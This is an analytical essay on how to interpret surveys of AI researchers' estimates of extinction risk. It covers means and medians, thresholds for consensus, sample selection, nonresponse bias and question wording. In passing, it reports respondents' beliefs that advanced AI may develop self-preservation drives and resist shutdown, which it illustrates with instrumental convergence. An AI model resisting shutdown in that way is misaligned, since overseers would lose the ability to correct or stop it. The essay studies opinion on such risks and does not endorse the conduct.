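*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) also separates uncertainty within a forecast from disagreement between forecasts, for ESPAI's questions about when AI will be able to do all human tasks or jobs. The median forecast gives this a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and the long gap between those dates reflects uncertainty within a forecast. To show disagreement, the paper reports the middle half of the forecasts for 2048, which ranges from 1% to 60%.

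Readers can also mistake a precise average for agreement. With 1,321 answers, the mean of 16.2% on the main extinction question has a margin of error of only about 1.2 percentage points. The error bars in Grace and colleagues' charts of the extinction results show this kind of precision. Surveying a hundred times as many people would make the bars a tenth as long, even if respondents disagreed just as much. On the timing questions, Adamczewski found that a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart.

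### A mean of 16% is not 16% of researchers

We can't tell from a mean answer of 16.2% how many people expect a catastrophe. The mean would be the same if every respondent had answered 16.2%, in which case nobody would think extinction or disempowerment more likely than not, or if 16.2% of them had answered 100% and everyone else 0%. In the real data, only about one in twenty answered 70% or more.

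AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns that people misread the median in the same way. In the 2022 survey, respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 14%, and 9% of them thought it at least 50% likely, up from 3% in 2016. They gave outcomes that were bad on balance a mean probability of 17%. The two means add up to 31%, but this doesn't mean that 31% of researchers expect AI to make the world worse.

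Means and medians can be much further apart than in ESPAI. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, the researchers' median probability that AI systems already had conscious experiences in 2024 was 1%, and the mean was 12.5%. For 2100, low answers pulled the mean down to 61%, below the median of 70%, so a writer can't assume that the mean will be the more dramatic figure.

The "average expert opinion" also depends partly on how the analyst averages the probabilities. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, one of 1% and 10% and the other of 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary mean is 5.5% for the first pair and 5.05% for the second, so it hardly changes when the lower forecast becomes ten times smaller. The geometric mean of odds changes more, from 3.2% to 1.0%. But it drops to zero if anyone answers 0% (unless someone else answers 100%, in which case it has no value), so analysts have to alter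 the most extreme ESPAI answers before using it.

### Do researchers agree that the risk is not negligible?

The best argument for a consensus is that most researchers reject the idea that the risk is negligible, even if they disagree about whether it is 2% or 40%. Grace and colleagues conclude that the majority of AI researchers saw a "nontrivial risk" of extinction or a similar catastrophe. They point out that the results were similar across several questions, in different surveys, and among respondents in academia and industry.

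"Nontrivial" needs a threshold before anyone can test this. In an earlier version of their report, Grace and colleagues set it at 5%. The general question gives these shares for 2023:

| Threshold | Share who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at or above it | Share who put it below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | 42% |
| 10% | 38% | 62% |
| 25% | About 10% | About 90% |

If a risk of 5% or more counts as non-negligible, a majority considers this risk non-negligible, but 42% disagree. The majority does not hold in every subgroup. The share who put the risk at 5% or more was 62% among authors with at least 100 citations, 56% among those with at least 10,000, and 48% among people who had worked in their field for 20 years or more.

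The claim has much more support with a threshold of 1%. At least three-quarters of respondents to the main question gave 1% or more, which many medical panels would count as consensus. The share can't be above 95%, because at least one respondent in twenty answered 0%.

A lower threshold would win more support but make the claim weaker. If "not negligible" means only "not exactly zero", a researcher who puts the risk at one in a billion and one who puts it at 90% both agree with the claim. The right threshold depends on what is at stake, so it can't be determined from the survey. Most people would ignore a 1% chance of rain but refuse to board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing.

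AI Impacts also makes a more modest argument, which the data support much better. People have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about human extinction, and the survey shows that this is false. Finding many researchers who reject a supposed consensus is enough to refute it, and 58% is far more than enough. This shows that researchers don't agree that AI is safe, but not that they agree it is dangerous.

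Grace and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the wide spread of answers. If there were strong evidence that a catastrophe was certain or implausible, and all the experts knew of and accepted it, their answers should cluster near one end of the scale. They don't, so either there is no such evidence, or many experts don't know of it or don't accept it.

The same test applies to the claim that researchers agree the risk is small. If "small" means below 5%, 42% of respondents to the general question agree, which is less than a majority. If it means below 10%, 62% agree, but the share is 53% on the main extinction question and 49% on the question about human inability to control AI. The climate panel's term "very unlikely" means a chance of at most 10%, so using it would raise these shares by including people who answered exactly 10%. But about a quarter of respondents to the main question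 gave 20% or more, so support on that question would be no higher than about 75%.

About 90% of respondents to the general question put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 25%, so at least that many think it less likely than not. This is closer to a consensus than any claim that the risk is small or that it is at least 5%. But this agreement would not reassure many people, because someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 40% also thinks it less likely than not.

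## Whose answers were collected

Every percentage from ESPAI describes the people who answered it. Applying one to "scientists" or "AI experts" in general assumes that AI Impacts asked the right people, and that those who replied think much like those who didn't. Either assumption can fail without the other, since a survey may get answers from nearly everyone in a group with no special knowledge, or from only a few people in a group that has it.

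No group is as obvious a choice for a survey about human extinction from AI as climate scientists are for one about climate change, and the groups that could be asked give very different answers.

### Authors of machine learning papers

Grace and colleagues argue that AI researchers are well placed to make educated guesses about the technology's future because they know it and have watched it progress. AI Impacts also invited every author it could reach from its chosen venues, so it could not pick people for their opinions.

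The objection is that a paper on image recognition is evidence only that its author understands image recognition. Whether AI causes extinction would also depend on how companies and governments behave. Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents may lack expertise in non-technical matters and in forecasting. Few respondents had studied the subject closely. Asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 10.3% chose "a great deal", the option for people with a particular interest in the topic.

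In a January 2024 comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI Impacts' post about the results, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano took the answers to mean that typical machine learning researchers have not thought very seriously about AI's impacts, but that their first reaction is to find a range of bad outcomes plausible. That reaction is worth knowing, but a scientific consensus is supposed to come from people who have examined the evidence.

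Career choice may also affect the answers. Another commenter on AI Impacts' post pointed out that people are more likely to become AI researchers if they think AI is promising. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard study, mentions that researchers who appreciate the technical difficulties may give higher estimates, while those who think the problems are solvable may give lower ones. Nobody has measured which influence is stronger.

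The boundaries of the field are also debatable. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the survey left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Adding four venues in 2023 had made little difference to the answers, but all six of the survey's venues are mainly technical. Researchers who study the present harms of AI could well answer differently.

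### Specialists in AI safety

AI safety researchers study how advanced systems might cause catastrophes and how to prevent them. They have read the arguments about these risks, which most machine learning researchers have not. Someone checking whether a bank's computers are secure would likewise ask a security specialist before an ordinary programmer. Elizabeth Anderson's ranking of expertise also puts active researchers on a subject above scientists in neighbouring fields.

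Estimates were much higher at a February 2026 meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk. The organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the lowest was 5%.

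All 59 therefore accept that the risk is at least 5%. Only 58% of ESPAI respondents accepted a similar claim on the general question about AI's long-run effects, so surveying a different group can turn a modest majority into unanimity. This unanimity is weak evidence of what scientists in general think, because the organisers had invited people who already worked on such dangers. One critic complained that the invitations favoured people who shared a set of ideas, and that calling them leaders made repetition of those ideas look like expert agreement. The organisers agreed that an event about existential risk selects for a certain outlook, but thought the attendees still held a wide range of views.

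An example shows how strong this kind of selection can be. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 young researchers put the risk at 50% and the other 900 put it at 1%, for a mean of 5.9%. Half of the worried group and one in fifty of the others then take jobs in AI safety, so the new field has 50 worried members and 18 unworried ones. Its median estimate is 50% and its mean is 37%, although nobody has changed their estimate.

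Selection doesn't show that the specialists are wrong, since some may have entered the field because they examined the arguments and found them sound. In medicine, too, people may choose a specialty because they think a disease is serious, but outsiders can check their claims against records of deaths and clinical trials. No such records exist for human extinction, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the specialists' concern came from studying the subject and how much was their reason for studying it.

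The same process reduces the number of sceptics. Someone who finds the subject baseless is unlikely to spend a career on it, so a survey of specialists will include few people who studied the arguments and rejected them.

### People with wider expertise in risk

A third option is to survey people who study many kinds of catastrophe. An AI catastrophe might involve engineered viruses, weapons or failures of government, and a machine learning researcher may know little about any of these.

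Grace and colleagues cite results from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% among experts on existential risk in general. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave a median of 0.38%.

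There were only 15 general experts, and the 95% confidence interval for their median ran from 1.9% to 14%, so these figures don't show that they were more worried than the AI experts. The general experts may also have chosen their subject out of concern, as AI safety researchers may have. Experts on nuclear weapons or disease had less reason to start out worried about AI, but they also knew less about it.

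### An audience that chose itself

The Harvard study is an extreme case of selection. In March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speak about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is also one of the study's two authors.

Before a public talk, 129 people answered a version of ESPAI's main extinction question by choosing from seven ranges of probability. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* analyses the 89 who answered again afterwards, only eight of whom were faculty or academic researchers of any kind. The median answer of the 89 rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which may have raised their estimates.

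About 72% of the audience answered the first survey, a much higher response rate than ESPAI's, but a high response rate can't correct for who chose to attend. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. A shift in opinion between the two surveys probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

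| Group | Number | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 (ESPAI main question) | 1,321 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no time limit | 5% |
| General experts on existential risk, 2022 (XPT) | 15 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI safety and existential-risk leaders, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience before the talk, 2026 | 89 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI if companies proceed largely unimpeded | In the 40–60% range |

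The questions and dates differ as well as the groups surveyed, so the table can't show how much of each gap comes from the choice of people. It does show why "experts say 25%" and "experts say 5%" can each be an accurate report of a survey.

### Two camps among AI researchers

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these differences. ("P(doom)" is informal shorthand for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% responded. The 111 respondents included a few AI safety researchers, most of whom Field knew from a fellowship in Cambridge. Only 87 respondents reached the last third of the survey.

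Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Field had drawn the statements from objections that AI experts raised in 42 earlier interviews. Field found that the answers tended to cluster into two patterns.

Some people see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Others see AI as an uncontrollable agent and tend to think that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

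These camps are patterns of correlation, and Field does not count how many people belong to each. Many respondents must share views with both. Overall, 78% agreed or strongly agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic ...", but 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". These shares add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

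The 78% would pass the 75% threshold for consensus that many medical panels use. But the statement is about what researchers should do, and it includes no estimate of the risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% could agree with it, since engineers routinely worry about failures much less likely than that.

### Familiarity with the arguments

Field also tested how well respondents knew AI safety terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims. For example, a system built to cure a disease and one built to win at chess would both do worse if someone switched them off, so both might resist shutdown, even though nobody gave them that goal.

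According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, that 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Repeating the abstract's claim would exaggerate how unfamiliar AI researchers are with the subject.

People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63% of respondents had little or no familiarity with "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. At least some respondents who were unfamiliar with the term therefore accepted a conclusion of the argument it refers to.

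Respondents who knew AI safety terms tended to be more concerned. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than humans, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The first group had only about two dozen people, so 15% is three or four of them. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

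Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Scepticism and unfamiliarity are linked in these data, but that doesn't show that the concerned camp is right. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who find the basic idea unconvincing may stop reading before they reach the technical terms.

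Field's recruitment could also have created part of the link between familiarity and concern. The safety researchers knew the vocabulary, were among the most concerned, and came mostly from a single fellowship. Their average scores are all consistent with a group of seven people. In a sample of about 90, seven people with high familiarity and high concern can noticeably strengthen a weak correlation.

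The choice of test also matters. Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts. A sceptic could make the same inference in the opposite direction and argue that people worry because they don't understand how the systems work. Neither inference shows whose beliefs about future AI are correct.

An experiment can give better evidence of cause and effect. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four texts: three warnings about advanced technology, or an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. With roughly 20 people per text, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only five minutes of reading, which is a poor substitute for knowing the research literature.

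Other surveys give mixed results. In ESPAI's 2023 round, people who had thought a lot about the issue gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think more about the subject because they are worried. At Harvard, familiarity with the arguments did not correlate significantly with people's estimates before the talk. After it, 60% of those with little prior familiarity raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Newcomers were easier to persuade, but that doesn't show whether the arguments were good.

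### What a 15% response rate leaves open

Even if people who publish AI papers are the right ones to ask, most of those invited to ESPAI in 2023 didn't answer. AI Impacts reports a response rate of 15%. The rate is 14% if only people who reached the end are counted, and 13% if it is calculated from every name on the original list, with or without a working address.

Low response rates are common in this kind of research. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, in which the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. The University College London (UCL) survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers had a rate of about 4%. One commenter on the 2023 results replied that leading medical journals ask for at least 60%. Even if 15% is normal for a large survey of busy people, we don't know what the other 85% think.

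The overall share is a weighted average:

share among everyone invited = 0.15 × share among respondents + 0.85 × share among nonrespondents

Suppose 15% of the people invited respond, and half of them put the risk at 5% or more. Those respondents are 7.5% of everyone invited. The share of everyone invited who would put the risk that high could be anywhere from 7.5%, if no nonrespondent would, to 92.5%, if all of the other 85% would. The answers alone can't narrow this range. Collecting more answers at the same response rate wouldn't narrow it either, because that only shrinks the margin of error, which covers chance differences in who is sampled.

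On the general question, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and 42% put it lower. Adding all the nonrespondents to the first group would raise its share to about 94%, and adding them all to the second would raise that group's share to about 91%. Both fall short of the strictest standard for consensus, the 95% that Peter Vickers proposed for scientific facts, so even a full response could not have produced a consensus by that standard on either side of the 5% line.

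About 1,560 published AI researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and about 1,140 gave it less. These counts are also certain, because they don't depend on what researchers who didn't respond would have said.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

To say more, an analyst has to assume something about the nonrespondents. The strongest common assumption is that they hold the same views as respondents, which would leave every published percentage unchanged. A weaker assumption is that a person's opinion affects their chance of replying only up to some limit.

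Suppose people who put the risk above some threshold are k times as likely to reply as everyone else. If their share among respondents is s, their share among everyone invited is s / (s + k(1 − s)). The table applies this formula to the general question.

| Who is more likely to reply | Share of all invited at 5% or more | Share of all invited at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| The more worried, by a factor of 3 | 32% | 17% |
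| The more worried, by a factor of 1.5 | 48% | 29% |
| Neither | 58% | 38% |
| The less worried, by a factor of 1.5 | 67% | 48% |
| The less worried, by a factor of 3 | 81% | 65% |

Christiano reasoned this way in the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. A factor of three seemed implausibly large to Christiano because the invitation mentioned only AI progress, and even a factor of two would have been surprising. Christiano suggested about 1.5, in either direction, because response rates differed by roughly that much between some demographic groups.

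This is a reasonable guess, but a bias of that size could still eliminate the majority. The share of researchers who put the risk at 5% or more drops below half once worried researchers are about 1.4 times as likely to reply as others. The claim that most AI researchers hold this view therefore depends on an assumption that nobody has tested directly. It is much safer to say that at least a large minority does.

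In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 nonrespondents. People working in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average, women were 66% as likely, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%.

Correcting for these gaps would probably change little. Respondents in industry and academia gave the same median extinction risk of 5%, and women were only about a tenth of the population. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave a higher median, 10%, so more replies from them would have raised the estimates. But such a correction covers only differences that appear in public records, such as age, career and citations, and not whether someone thinks a survey on extinction is worth 16 minutes.

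Another team's survey gives reason not to trust the exact median. In 2019, the team asked authors from two of the same conferences how good or bad the effects of high-level machine intelligence would be, and 524 of 2,652 (about 20%) replied. Grace and colleagues report that the respondents' median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with ESPAI's 5%. Differences in the respondents or the questionnaire could explain the gap.

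### Why Thomas Dietterich declined

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. Dietterich told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. Dietterich thought almost any answers to these questions could support alarming conclusions, and wanted researchers to analyse each risk carefully instead of guessing how much to worry.

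A refusal like this is harder to correct for than a missed email. If people decline a survey because they reject the idea behind a question, the results overstate how worried the field is. However, one prominent refusal doesn't show how often this happens.

Mitchell also received an invitation but ignored it, saying that she generally doesn't respond to strangers who ask her for more work. She suspected that the survey would attract junior people who get less email, which fits the lower response rate among highly cited researchers. At least one sceptic did respond. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, considers the extinction questions "baseless speculation" and later regretted taking part.

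AI Impacts accepts that some people decline because of their opinions. In the 2024 round, it gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only 12 did so, out of tens of thousands, and two of them said they wanted, among other things, to prevent consequences they expected from such research. On this thin evidence, AI Impacts suggests that such motives might account for about 10% of nonrespondents, but considers even that unlikely.

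Suppose 10% of nonrespondents refused for such reasons and would all have put the risk below 5%, while the rest would have answered as respondents did. The share putting the risk at 5% or more on the general question would then drop from 58% to 53%. If two in twelve had refused for such reasons, it would drop to just under 50%. AI Impacts is right that the effect would be small, but it could be enough to eliminate the majority.

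### How far AI Impacts' reply goes

AI Impacts has responded in several ways to the criticism that people worried about AI inflated the results. One response is that 95% of those who answered any question in the 2023 survey finished it, so few could have quit over the extinction questions.

This covers people who started the survey, but Dietterich never did. AI Impacts estimates that about 15% of the people who looked at the questions, or roughly 490, left without answering any. If all of them would have put the risk below 5%, counting them would lower the share who put it at 5% or more from 58% to 49%. That is an extreme case, because they could see only the first three pages, extinction came up only on the third, and many had probably left by then for other reasons.

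Dropouts were a bigger problem in 2022, when 73% of respondents finished and 559 of 738 answered the general question. Of those 559, 48% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. If everyone who didn't answer would have put it lower, the share among all 738 respondents would be about 36%, close to the 38% recorded in 2023. Some of the apparent fall in concern between the two rounds may therefore come from the higher completion rate in 2023, though probably not all of it.

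The vague invitation makes it hard for people to decide whether to respond based on the topic, but this works less well with people who follow the debate. The emails included some of the team's names and links to earlier rounds, which had received a lot of publicity. Dietterich's complaint that the questions were slanted "as in previous years" suggests that he knew about the earlier surveys. AI Impacts replies that response rates in 2022 did not vary systematically with the logos and affiliations used, though it admits that this was not a careful experiment.

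The most convincing evidence comes from people who had barely considered the subject. AI Impacts separately analyzed respondents who had given "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a cause, and their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

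Removing AI safety enthusiasts from the sample leaves the 5% median unchanged, so they did not produce it. Nonrespondents might still have given a different median. Everyone in the comparison chose to reply, and a researcher who thinks the topic is silly may have given it little thought and also closed the survey. If many did, the sample has too few sceptics, and removing the enthusiasts would not reveal that.

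The defence also makes it harder to present the result as expert knowledge, because the respondents least open to the charge of bias had thought least about the question. Those who had thought most about it gave higher estimates, but they are also the most likely to have come to the subject because they were worried.

AI Impacts acknowledges that nonresponse bias is hard to eliminate, and suggests offering some people much more than $50 and measuring how the results change. The commenter who criticised the response rate wanted a smaller random sample with higher pay, and Christiano agreed that this could be a good way to measure the bias. Grace replied under AI Impacts' post that an earlier offer of $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate. If persistent follow-up got 60% of a random sample of 1,000 authors to reply, and half of those who replied put the risk at 5% or more, the worst-case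 range for the share of the whole sample with that view would shrink from 7.5–92.5% to 30–70%.

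## How the wording changes the answers

Even if every researcher replied to a survey, a reader could still misread the question. Two large surveys of AI researchers, less than a year apart, produced results that seem to conflict but could come from the same group of people, because the surveys asked different questions. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 47% of those who received the main extinction question put the risk at 10% or more. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the University College London (UCL) survey, in which about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI.

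### Reading a question before its result

Five features of a question affect what its result means: the outcome, the cause, the time limit, the form of the answer, and whether the question mentions the danger. The outcome may be extinction alone, extinction or something comparable, or whatever the respondent has in mind. The answer may be, for example, a percentage, odds or a few words. Mentioning the danger makes people consider it even if they would never have raised it themselves.

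| Question | Outcome | Cause | Time limit | Answer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, main version | Extinction or disempowerment | Future AI advances | None | Percentage | 5% |
| ESPAI, control version | Extinction or disempowerment | Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | Percentage | 10% |
| ESPAI, 100-year version | Extinction or disempowerment | Future AI advances | 100 years | Percentage | 5% |
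| ESPAI, general question | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | High-level machine intelligence, assumed to exist | "In the long run" | 100% divided among five outcomes | 5% |
| UCL, open question | Respondent's choice | AI | None | Own words | None |

All the ESPAI questions in the table mention extinction, while the UCL question doesn't. Mentioning it is reasonable, because researchers can't estimate the probability of an outcome without being told what it is. But only the UCL result shows how many people bring up the danger unprompted. AI Impacts points out that half of its respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction.

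Adding a condition can also change what a question measures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* includes an "unimpeded" condition, so it does not measure the same thing as ESPAI.

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question, and AI researchers are clearly susceptible to it. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would be until high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of being feasible. They asked the other half how likely it was to be feasible within a given number of years. The 50% date was 17 years away according to answers in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate, so they weight them equally.

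Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" made an even larger difference. The combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116, even though an occupation consists largely of tasks. The questions also differed in that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and those asked about occupations had first considered specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver.

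Some wording changes make no visible difference. When Grace and colleagues added research on bias to their examples of AI safety research, respondents were about as likely as before to want society to prioritize such research more.

### Why loss of control drew a higher median

The main version of the question covers any catastrophe caused by AI advances. The control version covers only those that happen because people can't control advanced AI, so it excludes cases such as a group deliberately using AI to build a weapon. A consistent person therefore can't give the control version a higher probability than the main version, yet the median answer was 10% for the control version and 5% for the main version. The medians were also 10% and 5% in 2022, when about 150 people answered each version.

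In 2023, the control group's mean answer was 3.2 percentage points higher than that of the group given the main version. With groups of this size, a gap that large would arise less than one time in a hundred just because one group happened to contain more worried people. Some researchers would therefore very probably have given a higher answer to the control version than to the main one. The result doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves, because no respondent saw both versions.

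The median doubled from 5% to 10%, which makes this effect look bigger than it was. In the control group, 51% answered 10% or more, compared with 47% in the main group. Most people choose round numbers, so the median tends to jump from 5% to 10% as soon as half the group answers at least 10%. If another 4% of the main group had answered 10% instead of 5%, both medians would have been 10%.

The answers may be higher because a named cause makes an event easier to imagine. Someone might put the chance of missing a flight at 5% but the chance of missing it because of traffic at 10%, which is inconsistent because the first chance includes the second.

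Another possible explanation is that some respondents took loss of control for granted when answering the control version, which asked for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" the catastrophe. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that humans will lose control of AI, and a 25% chance of catastrophe if they do. The probability of a catastrophe through loss of control is then 10%, but the researcher will answer 25% if they read the question as "if we can't control it, how likely is the catastrophe?" The same researcher could give a lower answer to the main version without contradiction. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

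The result also weakens an argument that AI Impacts makes about the survey as a whole. AI Impacts reasons that people who put at least 5% on the catastrophe within 100 years, or through a specific cause, must put at least 5% on it happening at any time and for any reason. This holds if people's answers are consistent, but the control version suggests that some respondents give a narrower risk a higher probability. The 5% median doesn't depend on this argument, though, because it was the median answer to the main version.

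The 100-year limit lowered the mean, as expected, but by less than two percentage points, and it left the median unchanged. Perhaps most researchers think any catastrophe would come within a century, or perhaps they paid little attention to the limit. A version with a ten-year limit could help show which, since respondents who took the limit into account should give much lower answers.

The general question provides better evidence of inconsistency, because nearly everyone answered both it and one of the three extinction versions. Respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a mean probability of about 16.5% across the three versions, but they gave all "extremely bad" outcomes together a mean of 9%. Extremely bad outcomes include extinction and disempowerment, so some respondents must have given the broader category a lower probability than the narrower one.

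A few respondents may have had a good reason for this, such as expecting the catastrophe to come from AI less capable than high-level machine intelligence, or not counting disempowerment as extremely bad. These reasons probably don't explain the whole gap. The general question also made people divide 100% among good and bad outcomes, which may have reminded them how much probability they wanted to leave for the good ones.

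### Extinction is only part of the outcome

All three versions of the extinction question ask about extinction and disempowerment together. AI Impacts chose this broader wording to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive.

Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment may put 9% on extinction and 1% on disempowerment, or the reverse. The answer therefore sets an upper limit on that person's probability of extinction, but no lower limit above zero. The 53% of respondents who put the combined outcome below 10% must, if they are consistent, also put extinction below 10%. But the share who put extinction alone at 10% or more could be anything from zero to 47%.

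AI Impacts sees some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the answers. Some respondents commented that they had other risks in mind, and AI researchers often seem more worried about other things. So a headline that reports the median as "a 5% chance of extinction" probably overstates what researchers think about extinction. Readers might also picture the wrong cause, such as an engineered virus when a respondent was thinking of people gradually handing power to machines.

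### The same risk in odds

The largest known effect of wording on estimates of extinction risk comes from a 2023 report by Ezra Karger and colleagues on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Alongside the tournament, they surveyed 912 college graduates. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI alone.

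In a follow-up survey of the same sample, Karger and colleagues first showed people ten examples of probabilities, including the chance of dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn will become US president (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

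Since 5% is 1 in 20, the estimate for all causes was 750,000 times lower than before. The estimate for AI was 600,000 times lower.

Karger and colleagues introduced the odds format and the examples together, so their experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Odds make tiny probabilities easy to write. One in 30 million is about 0.0000033%, which few people would type into a box for percentages. The examples may also have pulled answers down, because anyone who thought extinction less likely than a given baby becoming president had to give odds below 1 in 10 million. To separate the effects, researchers could randomly assign people to four groups that answer in percentages or in odds, with or without the examples.

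These respondents were members of the public with a college degree, not AI researchers. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect "might apply at some scale" to their own respondents, but suggest that expertise and training with numbers might reduce it. None of the three versions of the extinction question in ESPAI's 2023 round used odds, so its results can't show how large the effect would be.

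AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that researchers who answer 5% believe the risk is tiny. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave answers such as 10% or 50%, which are even harder to explain as attempts to express a tiny risk.

This is a good reply to the idea that people rounded up a number they already had in mind. But many people may not have a number until someone asks for one, and the answer format can then influence what they come up with. The college graduates' median for extinction from all causes was 5% when they answered in percentages, so people can arrive at 5% in one format and at one in millions in another. High answers don't rule out this effect either, because a percentage scale could raise the estimates of worried and unworried people alike.

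AI Impacts also argues that if seeing examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, researchers who had thought more about the subject should give lower numbers, since they would already have come across such examples. Those researchers give similar or somewhat higher numbers. This is weak evidence against a lasting effect, however, because they may have started thinking about the subject because they were already worried.

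The strongest part of the reply is that AI Impacts knows of only one observation of the effect, and that the lower answers aren't necessarily better. A list of rare events could distort answers as much as a percentage scale does. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's figures might be too high or too low.

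The experiment makes threshold claims less secure. If a majority accepts "at least 5%" when answering in percentages, we don't know that a majority would also accept it when answering in odds. But the experiment doesn't show that the risk is tiny, or that AI researchers secretly think it is.

### The UCL survey

O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask for probabilities. They compiled a list of 165,226 people who had written preprints on AI between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and participants were unpaid.

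| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The rate is 4.3% if it counts only the people whose answers they analysed. Both figures are correct, but neither should be compared with rates from surveys that count respondents differently.

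In response to one question, 3,718 people wrote what one thing most worried them about AI. The team sorted the answers by hand into up to three of 51 categories each, so the percentages add up to about 137%. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%, or roughly 126 people.

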